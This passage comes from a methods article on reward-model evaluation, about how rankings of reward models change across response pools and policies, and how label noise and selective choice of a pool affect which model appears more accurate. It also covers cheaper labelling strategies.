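| Average | 73.7% | 71.2% | 64.8% |

The higher temperature raises every accuracy by 1 to 3 points but does not change the ranking. Changing the policy matters more, because G overtakes F on responses from Z. The next table assumes that each average lead has a standard error of 0.9 points from sampling prompts.

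| Comparison | Average lead | Range over the pools | 95% interval, prompts only | 95% interval, prompts and policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F over H | 8.8 | 6 to 11 | 7.0 to 10.6 | about 6 to 11 |
| G over H | 6.3 | 4 to 11 | 4.5 to 8.1 | about 3 to 10 |
| F over G | 2.5 | −4 to 7 | 0.7 to 4.3 | about −3 to 7 |

If the team resampled only prompts, it would report that F is significantly more accurate than G. Leaving out one policy at a time would not correct this mistake, because F's average lead stays positive, at 0.5 points without X, 1.5 without Y and 5.5 without Z. The reversal appears only in the separate results for Z, where G leads by 3.5 points, nearly three standard errors.

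One of the three pairs of reward models changes order. The share of pairs that change order can only stay the same or rise as a team adds pools, so it is hard to compare between studies. The chance that two random pools disagree about the order of two random reward models does not have this problem. F leads G in four pools and trails in two, so 8 of the 15 pairs of pools disagree about them. No pools disagree about the other two pairs of models, so the chance is 8/45, or 18 percent. The average Kendall's tau between pools is 0.64.

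Buckley and Voorhees treat two rankings as equivalent when the Kendall's tau between them is above 0.9, and as noticeably different when it is below 0.8. Those thresholds correspond to 5 and 10 percent of pairs changing order. They suit TREC, which compares dozens of systems, better than a comparison of three reward models, where one pair changing order lowers tau from 1 to 0.33.

A change of order may also be due to chance. Nelson and colleagues treat the order of two systems as uncertain if it reverses in more than 5 percent of resamples. Rankings based on GPT-4.1's labels and on human labels disagreed in 27 cases, and in 20 of these the human order was uncertain by this rule. A team should likewise report how many reversals are unlikely to be due to chance.

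In the example, the authors should publish two sentences like these:

> F was more accurate than H in all six pools, by an average of 8.8 percentage points (95 percent interval about 6 to 11, from resampling prompts and policies). F led G by 4 to 7 points on responses from policies X and Y, but G led by 3 to 4 points on responses from policy Z.

A developer who plans to use policy Z can then choose G, despite its lower average. The interval in the first sentence is still somewhat too narrow because there are only three policies. A t-interval that allows for the small sample, based on the three policies' average leads of 10.5, 9 and 7 points, runs from about 4 to 13 points.

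### Labels and the cost of new responses

Labels are usually the largest expense. A test with 12 pools, each containing four responses to each of 500 prompts, has 24,000 responses to label. Almost every response from a new policy needs its own label, because long responses from language models rarely match word for word. Search researchers, by contrast, can reuse many judgments because different systems often return the same documents. Nelson and colleagues avoided 66 percent of the judgments that separate evaluations would have needed.

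Labels are also less reliable on close pairs, where the team most needs them. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the errors are independent of the reward models' preferences, the measured lead of one model over another is the true lead multiplied by 1 − 2e. A 5-point lead appears as 4.5 points when 5 percent of the labels are wrong and as 2.5 points when 25 percent are wrong. At 25 percent, the team needs four times as many pairs to detect the lead as it would with perfect labels.

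Asking three people to vote on each pair would reduce the error rate from 25 to 16 percent. But detecting the same lead would then take about 1.6 times as many labels in total as it would with one label per pair. Some repeated labels are still useful because they let the team estimate the error rate.

### The freedom to choose a flattering pool

A team that tests several pools can choose to publish only the results from the one that favors its reward model. In the worked example, the developers of F could report a 7-point lead over G, the developers of G could report a 4-point lead over F, and both figures would be correct.

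Reporting only the most favorable pool can create a lead between two equally accurate reward models. If the difference measured in each pool has a standard error of 1.6 points, the most favorable of six independent pools will show a lead of about 2 points on average. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021) similarly argues that in search, the best system on any one test set is partly lucky. It recommends looking for methods that work well on many test sets, without using those test sets to make design decisions.

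To limit this freedom, a team can publish its choice of main pool, policies and tie rule before scoring any reward models, then report every pool it tested. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski already require a declared tie rule that does not depend on the labels. Releasing the responses would let other researchers try different pairings and filters. A team could still choose favorable policies at the start, so evaluations by outside researchers remain valuable.

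### Cheaper options

| Option | What it saves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Measure only how often the reward models agree in each pool | All labels | Which reward model is right |
| Label only the pairs that the reward models order differently | Labels for all other pairs | Each reward model's own accuracy |
| Use prompts with checkable answers | Human labels | Evidence about style, tone and open-ended tasks |
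| Use a judge for most labels and people for a sample | Most human labels | Independence, if the judge and the reward models share biases |
| Use one temperature | Two-thirds of the 12 pools | Any effect of temperature, including effects limited to one policy |
| Split an existing benchmark by policy | New responses and labels | A fair comparison, if the policies answered different prompts |

Comparing the accuracy of two reward models requires labels only for the pairs they order differently. If both order a pair the same way, they are both right or both wrong, so the pair does not affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on a quarter of 6,000 pairs, labeling those 1,500 gives the same estimate of the difference as labeling all 6,000. Zhang and colleagues use a similar cancellation to compare versions of a language model. When two versions write the same response, its score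 cancels out, so the response does not need to be scored. In controlled tests with two small models, this removed 56 and 90 percent of the scoring that remained after they merged exact copies.

The accuracies of two reward models on a pool can differ by no more than the share of pairs on which the models disagree. If they disagree on 2 percent of the pairs, their accuracies differ by at most 2 percentage points. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so a team can use it to find the pools where labels are most likely to reveal a difference in accuracy.

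A team with only a few policies may also do better to collect more responses per prompt than to add prompts. *Understanding and Predicting Characteristics of Test Collections in Information Retrieval* (2020) found that when few groups contributed to a TREC collection, judging more documents per query made it more reusable than adding queries did. Wen and colleagues found a similar advantage for more responses per prompt when they fixed the total number of responses. Neither more responses nor more prompts will reduce the uncertainty from having few policies. When money is short, it makes sense to drop temperatures before policies. Experiments have shown that changing the policies can reverse the order of reward models, but the evidence that changing the temperature can do so is still weak.
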